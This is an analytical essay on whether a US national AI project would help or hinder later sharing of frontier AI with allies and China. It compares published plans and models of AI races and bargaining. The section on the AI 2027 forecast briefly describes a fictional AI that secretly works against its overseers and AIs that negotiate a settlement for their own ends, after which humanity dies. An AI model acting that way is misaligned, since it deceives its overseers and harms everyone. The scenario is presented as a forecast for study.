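# Whether nationalizing frontier AI makes later internationalization easier or harder

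## What do nationalizing and internationalizing AI mean?

A government nationalizes frontier AI when it takes decisive control of the most advanced AI development, whether or not it owns the companies. Internationalizing frontier AI gives other states a share in deciding how to build or use it. Some people expect or want the United States government to take control first and share it with other countries later. Others think that taking control would make sharing it less likely. The idea of a government project has some official support. In a 2024 report, a commission advising the US Congress urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

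### Frontier AI and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can write, program and reason about physics, while older AI systems mostly did one job each. Private companies do nearly all of this work, and the leading ones are American. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a November ranking from an independent testing company, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4. Chinese developers trail. When Artificial Analysis (2026) relaunched its index in October, the leader scored 58 and the best open-weight model (the kind that developers release for anyone to download and run) scored 46. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had not yet released it. People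 usually measure a country's lead over its nearest rival in months, but twelve index points do not convert neatly into months.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some definitions are stricter, such as Hastings-Woodhouse's, which requires AI to match or exceed humans in every cognitive area. Current models probably fall short of both definitions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch chose both the tasks and the standard, so this result is only a rough guide.

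Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built it, but the word now appears in diplomatic statements about ordinary AI. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A US–China dialogue "on superintelligence" may therefore concern chatbots already on sale.

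### From regulation to full ownership

A government that wants control of an AI company has many options short of seizing it. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) sorts the US government's options into thirteen groups of policy levers, each ranging from fairly light oversight to something close to command. These options can be grouped more broadly into five forms, each with an American precedent cited in the paper.

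| Form | What the government does | Who owns the company | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation with security rules | Approves large training runs, sets cybersecurity standards, vets key researchers | Private investors | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Defence contracts | Pays companies to build models for military or official use | Private investors | Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works |
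| Equity stakes | Acquires shares, from a small holding up to a voting majority | Investors and the state | General Motors, 2009 |
| Merged consortium | Puts the leading companies' AI teams under one management | Varies | The War Industries Board of the First World War (a joint committee, so a partial match) |
| Full ownership | Buys out all the shareholders | The state | Conrail, the rail company, 1976 |

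A national AGI project is a single programme that one government runs or directs to build AGI. It would most naturally take one of the last two forms, though contracts might be enough.

People have proposed these forms for different reasons. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a five percent holding for US sovereign funds in each leading company. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, proposes full government ownership if the companies fail commercially, to turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Rivalry with China need not be a motive, and Beijing might well view such a project differently from one the Pentagon had started.

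Cheng and Katzke use "total nationalization" for a transfer of full ownership and control to the state, and "soft nationalization" for a gradual build-up of the other levers. They expect the soft kind because, they argue, a full takeover would remove the competition that American policymakers credit for the country's lead. They also argue that it would be hard to carry out, since the parent companies are each worth more than a trillion dollars and their AI labs are hard to separate from the rest of the business, and that the government could probably meet its security goals with much less trouble. A commenter on the post, Akash, objected that these obstacles apply in normal times, and that a government thoroughly alarmed about superintelligence would overcome them. The reply was that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government is likely to want only certain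 kinds of control.

That reply holds up fairly well even if Akash is right about how an alarmed government would behave, because US law may already let the government control AI companies without owning them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and can control the distribution of the supplies those contracts need. A president might use these powers to send the advanced computing hardware to one government project. Nobody outside the project could then train a frontier model, even though the ownership of the AI companies would not have changed. It is disputed whether the Act allows this, particularly without the agreement of Congress or the courts.

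A state can also own part of a company without controlling it. A five percent stake would bring the state some dividends but, by itself, no power over what the company trains or releases. A golden share would give the state a veto over major decisions but little or no dividend income.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, finds the same gap between ownership and control in China. The state there already steers private AI companies through licensing, procurement, the allocation of computing power and party channels, so it has less need to seize them. It can turn a lab into a national asset "without changing the nameplate on the door". The article focuses on who holds a model, who may release it, who gets access, and who has the final decision. A foreign government would want to know the same things before signing an agreement, since it couldn't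 rely on a promise to halt a training run from someone without the power to do so. Washington already has some influence over these decisions, even though the leading companies are still privately owned.

### Degrees of internationalization

The shallowest way for states to share a technology is a contact agreement, in which they exchange information or warn each other of incidents. The United States and China reached one in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, CBS News reported. Plans for a follow-up dialogue in Shenzhen also included sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

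In a limits agreement, each state keeps its own programme and accepts restrictions that others can check. The United States and the Soviet Union made such an agreement in 1987, when they gave up their intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their sites. For AI, much of the means of checking still needs to be developed. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dedicated team for this inside a US project, whose work would include controls embedded in AI chips.

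AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. On paper this restricts both countries, but unless each can check whether the other is complying, it is closer to a statement of principle than to a limits agreement.

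Joint control is the deepest degree of internationalization. States own or run the technology together, as the partner agencies do with the International Space Station. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal, would similarly have put atomic energy under an international authority.

Any claim about "sharing" AI should also specify which states would share it. Cheng and Katzke wonder whether soft nationalization might lead to an American-led alliance of Western countries, modeled on NATO. Such an alliance could run its AI jointly without having any agreement with China. A national project could conceivably make the alliance easier to form and a deal with China harder to reach.

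### What "easier" means, and compared with what

Nationalization could make an agreement easier by making it more likely, deeper or quicker to reach, but it need not do all three. Two governments that firmly control their own laboratories might set up a hotline within weeks and never come close to joint control. Someone who cares mostly about accidents might count the hotline as success, but someone who wants shared ownership would not.

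Discussions of treaties usually give too little weight to time. The Cairo Review article suggests that AI models may be less than a year from improving themselves without human intervention, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, though it adds that there is no clear definition of when this process takes off. If the estimate is even roughly right, an agreement that takes a decade to negotiate would be finished after the decisions it was meant to govern had already been made.

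The answer also depends on the alternative to a national project, so that alternative has to be specified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a national project gave a one-in-five chance of an agreement with China on AI limits. That would be better than an alternative that gave one in twenty, but worse than one that gave one in three. One possible alternative is private labs under national regulation, where companies keep building the models and the government sets and enforces rules.

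Another candidate is to negotiate directly now, without waiting for a national project or a bigger lead. So far, negotiation has produced the incident channel and the statement on military decisions, and the prospects for more are mixed. The Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) summarizes the two presidents' positions in November. Governments can also combine these approaches. The Cairo Review cites a suggestion from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, that the United States use its lead to build a global governance body that might include China. That plan uses a national lead as leverage without requiring a government takeover.

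A fair comparison also has to allow for the circumstances that make nationalization likely. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards much tighter control: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Such a shock would damage relations with Beijing whoever was running the labs. If the government then nationalized the labs and talks failed, it would be easy to blame nationalization for damage the shock had done. The comparison should therefore be between a national project and its alternative after the same shock.

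### The two opposing claims

Supporters say that a government in charge of its country's frontier AI could speak for all of it. It could secure a clear lead, offer rivals something they want in exchange for accepting limits or joining in shared control, and then make its own developers keep to the deal. On this view, the government should negotiate from strength, because if it tries to bargain before getting ahead, it has less to offer and less power to deliver what it promises.

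Critics say that a national project would entrench the rivalry it was meant to end. Especially if the military controlled the project, other countries would take it as evidence that the United States was building a weapon, and would speed up their own work. Secrecy would cut off the scientific contacts and block the inspections that a serious agreement needs. Officials who had won a lead at great expense would then find reasons to keep it instead of sharing it as promised.

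The first part of the critics' claim describes a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if no state intends to attack. For example, a government might put guards and vetted staff into its AI labs only because it fears spies. Its rival sees the guards and the new military contracts but not the motive, and does the same, which seems to confirm the first government's fears. The Cairo Review describes this pattern without using the term. It says Chinese analysts cite Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and the company's engineers working inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let private values override security, while American analysts often regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. The article calls both readings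 incomplete. If it describes these views accurately, a security dilemma can begin well before anyone launches a national AGI project, and can also arise when labs are private and nationally regulated.

The secrecy in the critics' claim would come largely from classification, which legally restricts information to people a government has cleared to see it. In the United States, a person generally needs both a clearance, which follows a background check, and a work-related reason to see the particular material. Cheng and Katzke write that Washington's levers include classifying AI research, as it did with stealth technology, and requiring key researchers to hold clearances. A government can also classify selectively. For instance, it could keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) secret and still show other countries how it tests the model for dangerous abilities.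 The Cairo Review doubts that it is wise to keep those evaluations classified inside the US government as self-improving AI comes closer.

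## What did plans for a US AGI project propose for other countries?

Between June 2024 and July 2025, a congressional commission, the head of an AI company and several researchers published plans or forecasts for how the United States might develop AGI. Most covered chips, spying or electricity at length, with much less on other countries. The plans that would offer rivals something mostly do so late, and only two explain what might make the United States deliver it.

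### A deal once the United States has won

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known of these plans in June 2024 in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Project*, he predicts that some kind of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks it is the only sane option. He expects the government to work with the labs much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without necessarily owning anything. This might take the form of a joint venture between the cloud companies, the AI labs and the government, which the labs would join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site. Among the forms of nationalization, this is closest to the merged consortium.

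In Aschenbrenner's plan, other countries would take part at two levels. The inner group would be an alliance of democracies that build superintelligence together. He names the United Kingdom (for Google DeepMind), Japan and South Korea (for their place in the chip supply chain), and the NATO countries (for their industry). His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Aschenbrenner thinks a similar pact would bring in more talent and resources, give the alliance control of the whole supply chain, and put some check on how its members used their power.

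The outer group could include almost any country, including dictatorships. He models it on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology, and on the international inspection agency and non-proliferation treaty that followed. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with these countries and promise not to use it offensively against them. They would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deployed, and accept restrictions on uses that could be military as well as civilian.

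The offers to allies and to the outer countries are very different. If the United States actually copied the Quebec Agreement, its allies would get something close to joint control, with a share in the work and a say in its use. The outer countries would get the products of a technology they had promised never to build. This would not really be a limits agreement, because they would have no frontier programme left to limit. They would also have no part in running the American one.

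In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should offer China a deal "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". By then, he argues, China and other adversaries would know that they had lost and would have to negotiate. Washington would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, and they would accept non-proliferation and safety rules. He proposes no earlier offer and calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", since either side could gain so much by breaking it that neither could trust the other to comply.

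It's hard to say when that moment would come. Aschenbrenner puts a healthy lead at about two years, but he thinks a few months could be decisive if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. Two years might give diplomats time to work out a serious agreement, but a lead of a few months might leave them almost no time between the point when an American victory became clear and the victory itself. He doesn't say who in Washington would judge that victory was clear, or how Beijing would come to agree.

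China would also have to trust the US to keep its promise of non-interference. Earlier in the chapter, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would probably let its owner disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. If he is right, China could no longer deter the US from breaking that promise.

Aschenbrenner predicted that in 2026 AI would be able to outdo PhDs at raw problem-solving and Washington would begin to ask whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project. That AI now exists, and a commission raised the question as early as November 2024, but the leading American labs are still separate private companies. Washington and Beijing have agreed on an incident channel before either side has won, although this is much smaller than the treaty he dismissed.

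### Projects with no offer to other countries

In the first item of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urges Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commission uses AGI to mean AI that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence.

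It asks Congress to give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asks Congress to direct the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill defence orders before other orders.

The recommendation is limited to getting to AGI first, with no role for allies and no plan for sharing AGI later. Elsewhere in the same list, however, the commissioners suggest that the government develop quantum technology "unilaterally or with key international partners", and that it work with allies to slow China's military development.

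Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios in *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch. He also said it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. The recommendation is short enough that a president could still add an offer to other countries, but Congress would be paying for a race, and nothing in the text would give anyone the job of planning what to do afterwards.

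Some supporters of a large national programme disliked the commission's model. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, argues for something like the Apollo moon programme instead. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They point out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. But civilians ran Apollo in public and produced technology with many uses, whereas the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to make one weapon.

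Chessen and Martell's programme would, among other things, help schools and small businesses use AI, pay for research that companies neglect, and build power stations. Its last element is "careful AGI diplomacy" to keep the rivalry with China from escalating. They think that presenting the work as peaceful science would reduce the risk of conflict, whereas a Manhattan Project might provoke a militarized race.

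This is friendlier than the commission's plan, but it doesn't offer China a share in AGI or propose limits that both countries would accept. Apollo, though open, was also a race against the Soviet Union. Allies have no stated role in the programme, and its goals all concern the United States: AGI should be trustworthy, reflect American values, benefit Americans broadly and strengthen the country's security and economy.

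Chessen and Martell have a reason to worry less about a handover. They reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" and think it will be a general-purpose technology. They also think the spread of modern AI around the world is already irreversible and that attempts to restrict the knowledge will probably fail. If they are right, there may never be a single American secret to share. The spread of that knowledge would help other countries get AI, but it wouldn't give them any say over the most dangerous systems, and it would make limits harder to enforce.

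### A widening coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more political arrangement, an "entente" of democracies that would try to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the passage to attack it in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024).

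Amodei's coalition would use military superiority as a stick and a share in the benefits of AI as a carrot. It would offer that share to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy for promoting democracy. Its worst adversaries would become isolated, and would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain and giving up competing with the democracies. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace. He introduces the idea only as a "current guess", in a line included in the extracts that Lockwood published with comments.

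In the passage, Amodei does not call for any government to take over an AI company, so the coalition could presumably rely on private ones, including his own. He would also start sharing earlier than Aschenbrenner, since countries could join during the competition and their support would help the coalition win. A rival could join too, but probably near the end.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei also differ in how they would treat authoritarian governments. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs. Amodei wants countries to support a strategy of promoting democracy, and another of Lockwood's extracts describes an AI that dictators could not block or censor, which might create "a wind at the backs of dissidents". A small autocracy that mainly wanted better medicine might accept this, but China's Communist Party could reasonably see it as a threat to its hold on power.

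Tegmark objects that nobody yet knows how to control AGI, so a race to build it would have no human winner. He wants the United States and China each to set domestic safety standards for AI, for their own reasons, as they already do for medicines. Companies could sell any AI tool that met the standards, but they could not sell AGI until someone showed that it could be controlled. The two governments would then have reason to harmonize their rules and press other countries to follow. This would produce something like a limits agreement without a national project or a clear American lead, but only if both governments came to believe that uncontrolled AGI threatened them. A government that thought it could control AGI well enough would have much less reason to wait.

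Amodei's company, Anthropic, has kept to the general idea of democratic leadership, arguing in a 2026 statement that elected governments, not authoritarian ones, should be responsible for AI's rules and norms. Amodei has also called for stronger government powers over AI companies. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a June essay in which Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of powerful models if independent assessors judged the risk unacceptable. Regulating private labs this way doesn't require a national project.

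### A forecast of how officials might behave

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as an attempt to predict what would happen, not a recommendation. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. It is included with the proposals because it describes in unusual detail how a government in a race might treat its allies and rivals.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. China moves towards nationalization first, in mid-2026, when it begins to merge its AI research into one state-backed effort. In February 2027 a White House memo lists options up to full nationalization of OpenBrain, but the president's advisers warn that this would destroy what makes the company valuable. He settles for tighter security. After Chinese spies steal one of the company's models, military and intelligence staff join its security team, and its employees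 later need security clearances.

Allies learn very little. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to the UK's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the British see none of the models it uses internally. In August 2027, the United States finally gives useful information and limited access to its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to build goodwill in case of a conflict.

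Officials also prepare to use the Defense Production Act, if China threatens the American lead, to take data centres from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise the company's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent, compared with 10 percent for its Chinese rival. The Pentagon draws up a plan for attacking Chinese data centres. Diplomats consider an arms control treaty, but most officials would rather increase the American lead. The Chinese government is more interested in a treaty because it is behind, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

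The scenario then splits into two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States concentrates its computing power and brings outside researchers and overseers into OpenBrain. A committee of company leaders and government officials ends up controlling a superintelligence that follows the committee's wishes. China's superintelligence is weaker and does not share its makers' goals. According to the AI 2027 website's summary, the United States makes a deal with the Chinese AI itself, giving it resources in deep space in return for cooperation now. The deal does not involve sharing control with China's government.

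The committee releases its AI to the public, and growth and prosperity follow. But the summary introduces this with the word "Thankfully", which is fair, since the committee could have kept the benefits to itself. In the "race" ending, officials let OpenBrain continue with an AI that is secretly working against them. The two countries also reach a settlement in that ending, but their AIs negotiate it to serve the AIs' own ends, and humanity does not survive.

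The scenario's assumption that one company would be clearly ahead already looks doubtful. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) notes that several American companies were competing for the lead at the start of the year. Its newer scenario puts OpenBrain only a month ahead of two rivals. A government that wanted one national project would then have to merge companies that were nearly equal, which could be much harder than giving more chips to a clear leader.

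### Allied partners and foreign shareholders

Two researchers proposed plans that included foreign partners from the start. The plan closer to a government project is by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024), written in September 2024 and posted more widely in July 2025, he proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies carry out frontier training runs together. He thinks such a partnership could be safer, more legitimate and less adversarial than a project run by one state or by the big technology companies.

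He would build a wider system around this partnership. In outline, each country would regulate training runs above a computation threshold, initially 10^26 arithmetic operations. An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that these national rules met a common standard. It would also promote research, access to AI and the sharing of its benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips.

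Belfield focuses on chips because few companies can make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that the system would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for huge data centres.

The partnership would make agreements with adversaries only in its fifth and last phase, after its members had agreed on a pilot, run it, increased their investment and brought in the remaining projects. Under the wider system, a rival that accepted inspection could in principle qualify for chips sooner, without joining the partnership. Belfield expects all this may take years or decades. If Aschenbrenner is even roughly right about the speed of AI, the last phase would come far too late.

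The chip agreement would put more pressure on importers than on the United States, whose companies design most of the best AI chips. But these companies depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands could perhaps use that dependence to hold the US government to its promises, if they were willing to risk a serious quarrel with the country that protects them.

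Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would avoid a national project altogether. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide buy shares in them, which Chinese investors could do too. In his main example, a single American company might let each foreign country hold up to 20 percent. He thinks the present system already roughly resembles this and that nationalization would be a step away from it.

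The US government could block the company's unsafe products, stop it from developing more advanced models until they met government standards, and vet its technical staff. But the government would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Foreign countries would receive their stake before AGI existed, so they would not have to rely on American generosity afterward.

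Bostrom argues that this would also be fairer than a nationalized project. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so even if they all had equal stakes in a nationalized project, nearly 96 percent of people would have none. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The American project would have a coefficient of about 0.96, while he puts worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, both figures are close to the maximum, and Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence.

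Owning shares might not bring much control, either. Bostrom suggests that ordinary shares might carry one vote each and founders' shares 1,000. If 1 percent of the shares were founders' shares and the rest were ordinary, a country that bought a fifth of the company in ordinary shares would have less than 2 percent of the votes. He also suggests an intermediate class with ten votes a share, possibly only for citizens of countries that agreed to rules for responsible AI. A rival could therefore gain more influence by accepting limits, which is a more concrete incentive than most of the other plans offer.

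He also asks what foreigners could do if Washington broke its promises. The company might spread its data centres over several countries, as far as security allowed, so that the host governments could seize them as a last resort. He also mentions a technical arrangement that would let several parties, acting together, disable critical AI hardware remotely. Foreign data centres make an American promise more believable, but they also make the AI easier to steal. Aschenbrenner would instead build the computing clusters in the United States, where spies and foreign governments would find them harder to reach.

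### What would bind the leader to share?

The table compares the seven plans and forecasts. The last column lists only what would constrain the United States after it had taken the lead, so it leaves out promises and good intentions.

| Plan or forecast | Members | What rivals are offered | When | What would bind the leader to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The US, the UK, Japan, South Korea, NATO and other democracies | Non-interference and peaceful benefits, if they accept non-proliferation and safety rules | Once a US victory is clear | |
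| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | The US | Nothing | No time given | |
| Amodei's entente | A coalition of democracies | The benefits of AI, if they stop competing with democracies | Gradually, with adversaries last | |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | OpenBrain's leaders and US officials | Resources in space for China's AI | After both countries have superintelligence | |
| Chessen and Martell | The US | Diplomacy to prevent escalation | During the programme | |
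| Belfield | The US, its allies and companies | Possible access to chips if they accept inspection, and later agreements | Chips after certification, agreements in the last phase | Allies inside the project, and an agency with a duty to promote sharing |
| Bostrom | Shareholders from any country | Shares, perhaps up to 20 percent per country | Before AGI exists | Property law, treaties and data centres abroad |

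The last column is empty for Aschenbrenner, the commission, Amodei, *AI 2027*, and Chessen and Martell. This matters most for Aschenbrenner and Amodei, because they expect the leader to share. The commission and Chessen and Martell promise no share to enforce. The two entries that do appear are fairly weak. A determined US government could overrule Belfield's agency or ignore Bostrom's shareholders, though it would face worse consequences than if it quietly declined to share something it had never offered.

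Aschenbrenner comes closest to filling the gap by citing the Quebec Agreement. A consent clause like the one Roosevelt and Churchill signed would give allies a formal say over how the United States used superintelligence. It would not oblige the United States to share anything with China, and an ally might well use its say to block such sharing. Amodei's coalition has a more practical reason to share, because it needs other countries' support to win. That reason would weaken as the coalition pulled ahead.

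## Does a larger lead make sharing more likely?

Supporters of negotiating from strength have two reasons for wanting a country to gain a lead before it makes an offer. A country that is well ahead can slow down and make its AI safe without losing the race. It can also press a rival to accept terms the rival would otherwise refuse. Aschenbrenner's plan relies on both. The two reasons need separate tests, because a government could spend its whole lead on safety work and still share nothing.

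### A lead as time to slow down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument about time into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 minus "enmity" to the others. Enmity runs from 0, when the losers don't mind who wins, to 1, when they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

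If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins. It chooses a safety level equal to its capability gap over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but then its AI would have only about a 0.3 chance of working. If it lets the leader win, it has a 0.6 chance of an outcome that it values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.3. So it gains nothing by cutting its safety to win. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would overtake it. With the same enmity and a gap of 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 1 and still win.

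A bigger lead therefore makes the winner safer in this model, and only the lead over the nearest competitor counts. This strengthens the case for a national project. The two leading AI companies in late 2026 are both American, so merging all the American developers would leave a Chinese company as the runner-up and immediately widen the lead, even if nobody's research sped up. But enmity would probably rise too, since the Chinese government presumably minds losing to the United States more than OpenAI minds losing to Anthropic. Armstrong and colleagues think that merging teams would usually reduce the danger. With maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is two thirds with two teams and five sixths with five.

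In this model the teams choose their safety levels only once. A real government would have to decide, month after month, to hold back while a rival caught up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models something closer to that decision. Its two competitors can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Disaster becomes possible once the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh describe the competitors as firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

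They find that if the danger is low enough, both competitors race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer stable, because the leader does better by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never does. At levels of danger in between, the competitors may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When they hold back, the leader pauses at some point and the follower keeps racing until it catches up. After that, they move forward together, no faster than safety research allows.

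This is a problem for the strength view, because the leader uses up its lead by pausing, and the two are level by the time they hold back together. A government that uses a six-month lead for safety work can't also keep it as leverage. The leader may also refuse to pause. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, slowing down while its rival keeps racing lowers the leader's payoff by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to make it race. And if safety research is too far behind at the start, the leader never slows down.

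The two models differ on whether openness helps. Armstrong and colleagues find the least danger when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, because a team that learns a rival is close has more reason to cut corners on safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because each competitor can build a secret lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant to a treaty, which depends on each side being able to react when the other breaks it.

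Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it learning to make AI behave as intended. He wants to gain that time through coordination, without giving up the American lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts the best US models at least several months ahead of China's. It suggests that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models. The present lead is probably too short to provide Amodei's year or two. A lead of 12 to 24 months might be enough, but the United States would have to use up most or all of it. Neither the chip controls nor the limits on training require a government takeover.

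Getting ahead can also shorten the time available. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company in the lead accelerates the whole field, and the same may well be true of a country.

### Would one project widen the lead?

Davidson and Hadshar, who compared a single Western AGI project with several, think the size of the American lead is the main influence on how hard the United States and China race. They say speeding up American development could actually reduce racing, because a country that is further ahead has more room to slow down later. Putting all the West's AI chips into one project looks like an obvious way to speed up.

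They give several reasons why this might not widen the lead. China might merge its own projects in response, and might do it faster or more efficiently. It might also try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. The American project would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies it replaced, and less inventive because fewer teams would be trying different ideas. A commenter on their post added that thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and debugging can make two teams with identical chips progress at very different speeds. On this view, a single project would probably be run less well than the best of several competing companies.

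Merging would also take time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merged project could do in ten months what the separate companies would do in a year, but lost three months to reorganisation. It would finish that work a month later than they would have. It could make up the lost time afterwards, but only if the critical stage were still far enough away.

Theft could also shrink the lead. A single project might be harder to steal from than several companies, but spies would have more reason to try and might start earlier. Davidson and Hadshar can't tell which effect would be larger.

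Even with a wider lead, the project's leaders might not slow down at the crucial moment, because doing so could be politically harder if Washington had created the project to beat China. This is the most serious objection to the argument about time, since it applies even if the merger succeeds technically.

Davidson and Hadshar find it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power in one project. They also guess that racing with China would probably intensify, though it might not if China lacked the chips to respond. That exception looks fairly plausible now. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. However, Anthropic is arguing for export controls. A China short of chips could also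 still try theft or a blockade.

### A lead as leverage

The argument about leverage is about bargaining between hostile states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the puzzle of why states go to war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be a settlement that both would prefer. In the paper's example, two people are dividing $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so any division that gives each more than $30 is better for both.

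The two people have $40 to bargain over, the sum of their costs of fighting. Now suppose one of them is stronger and has an 80 percent chance of winning. Fighting is worth $60 to the stronger person and nothing to the weaker one, which still leaves $40 to bargain over. The stronger person can demand more, but a settlement is no easier to find.

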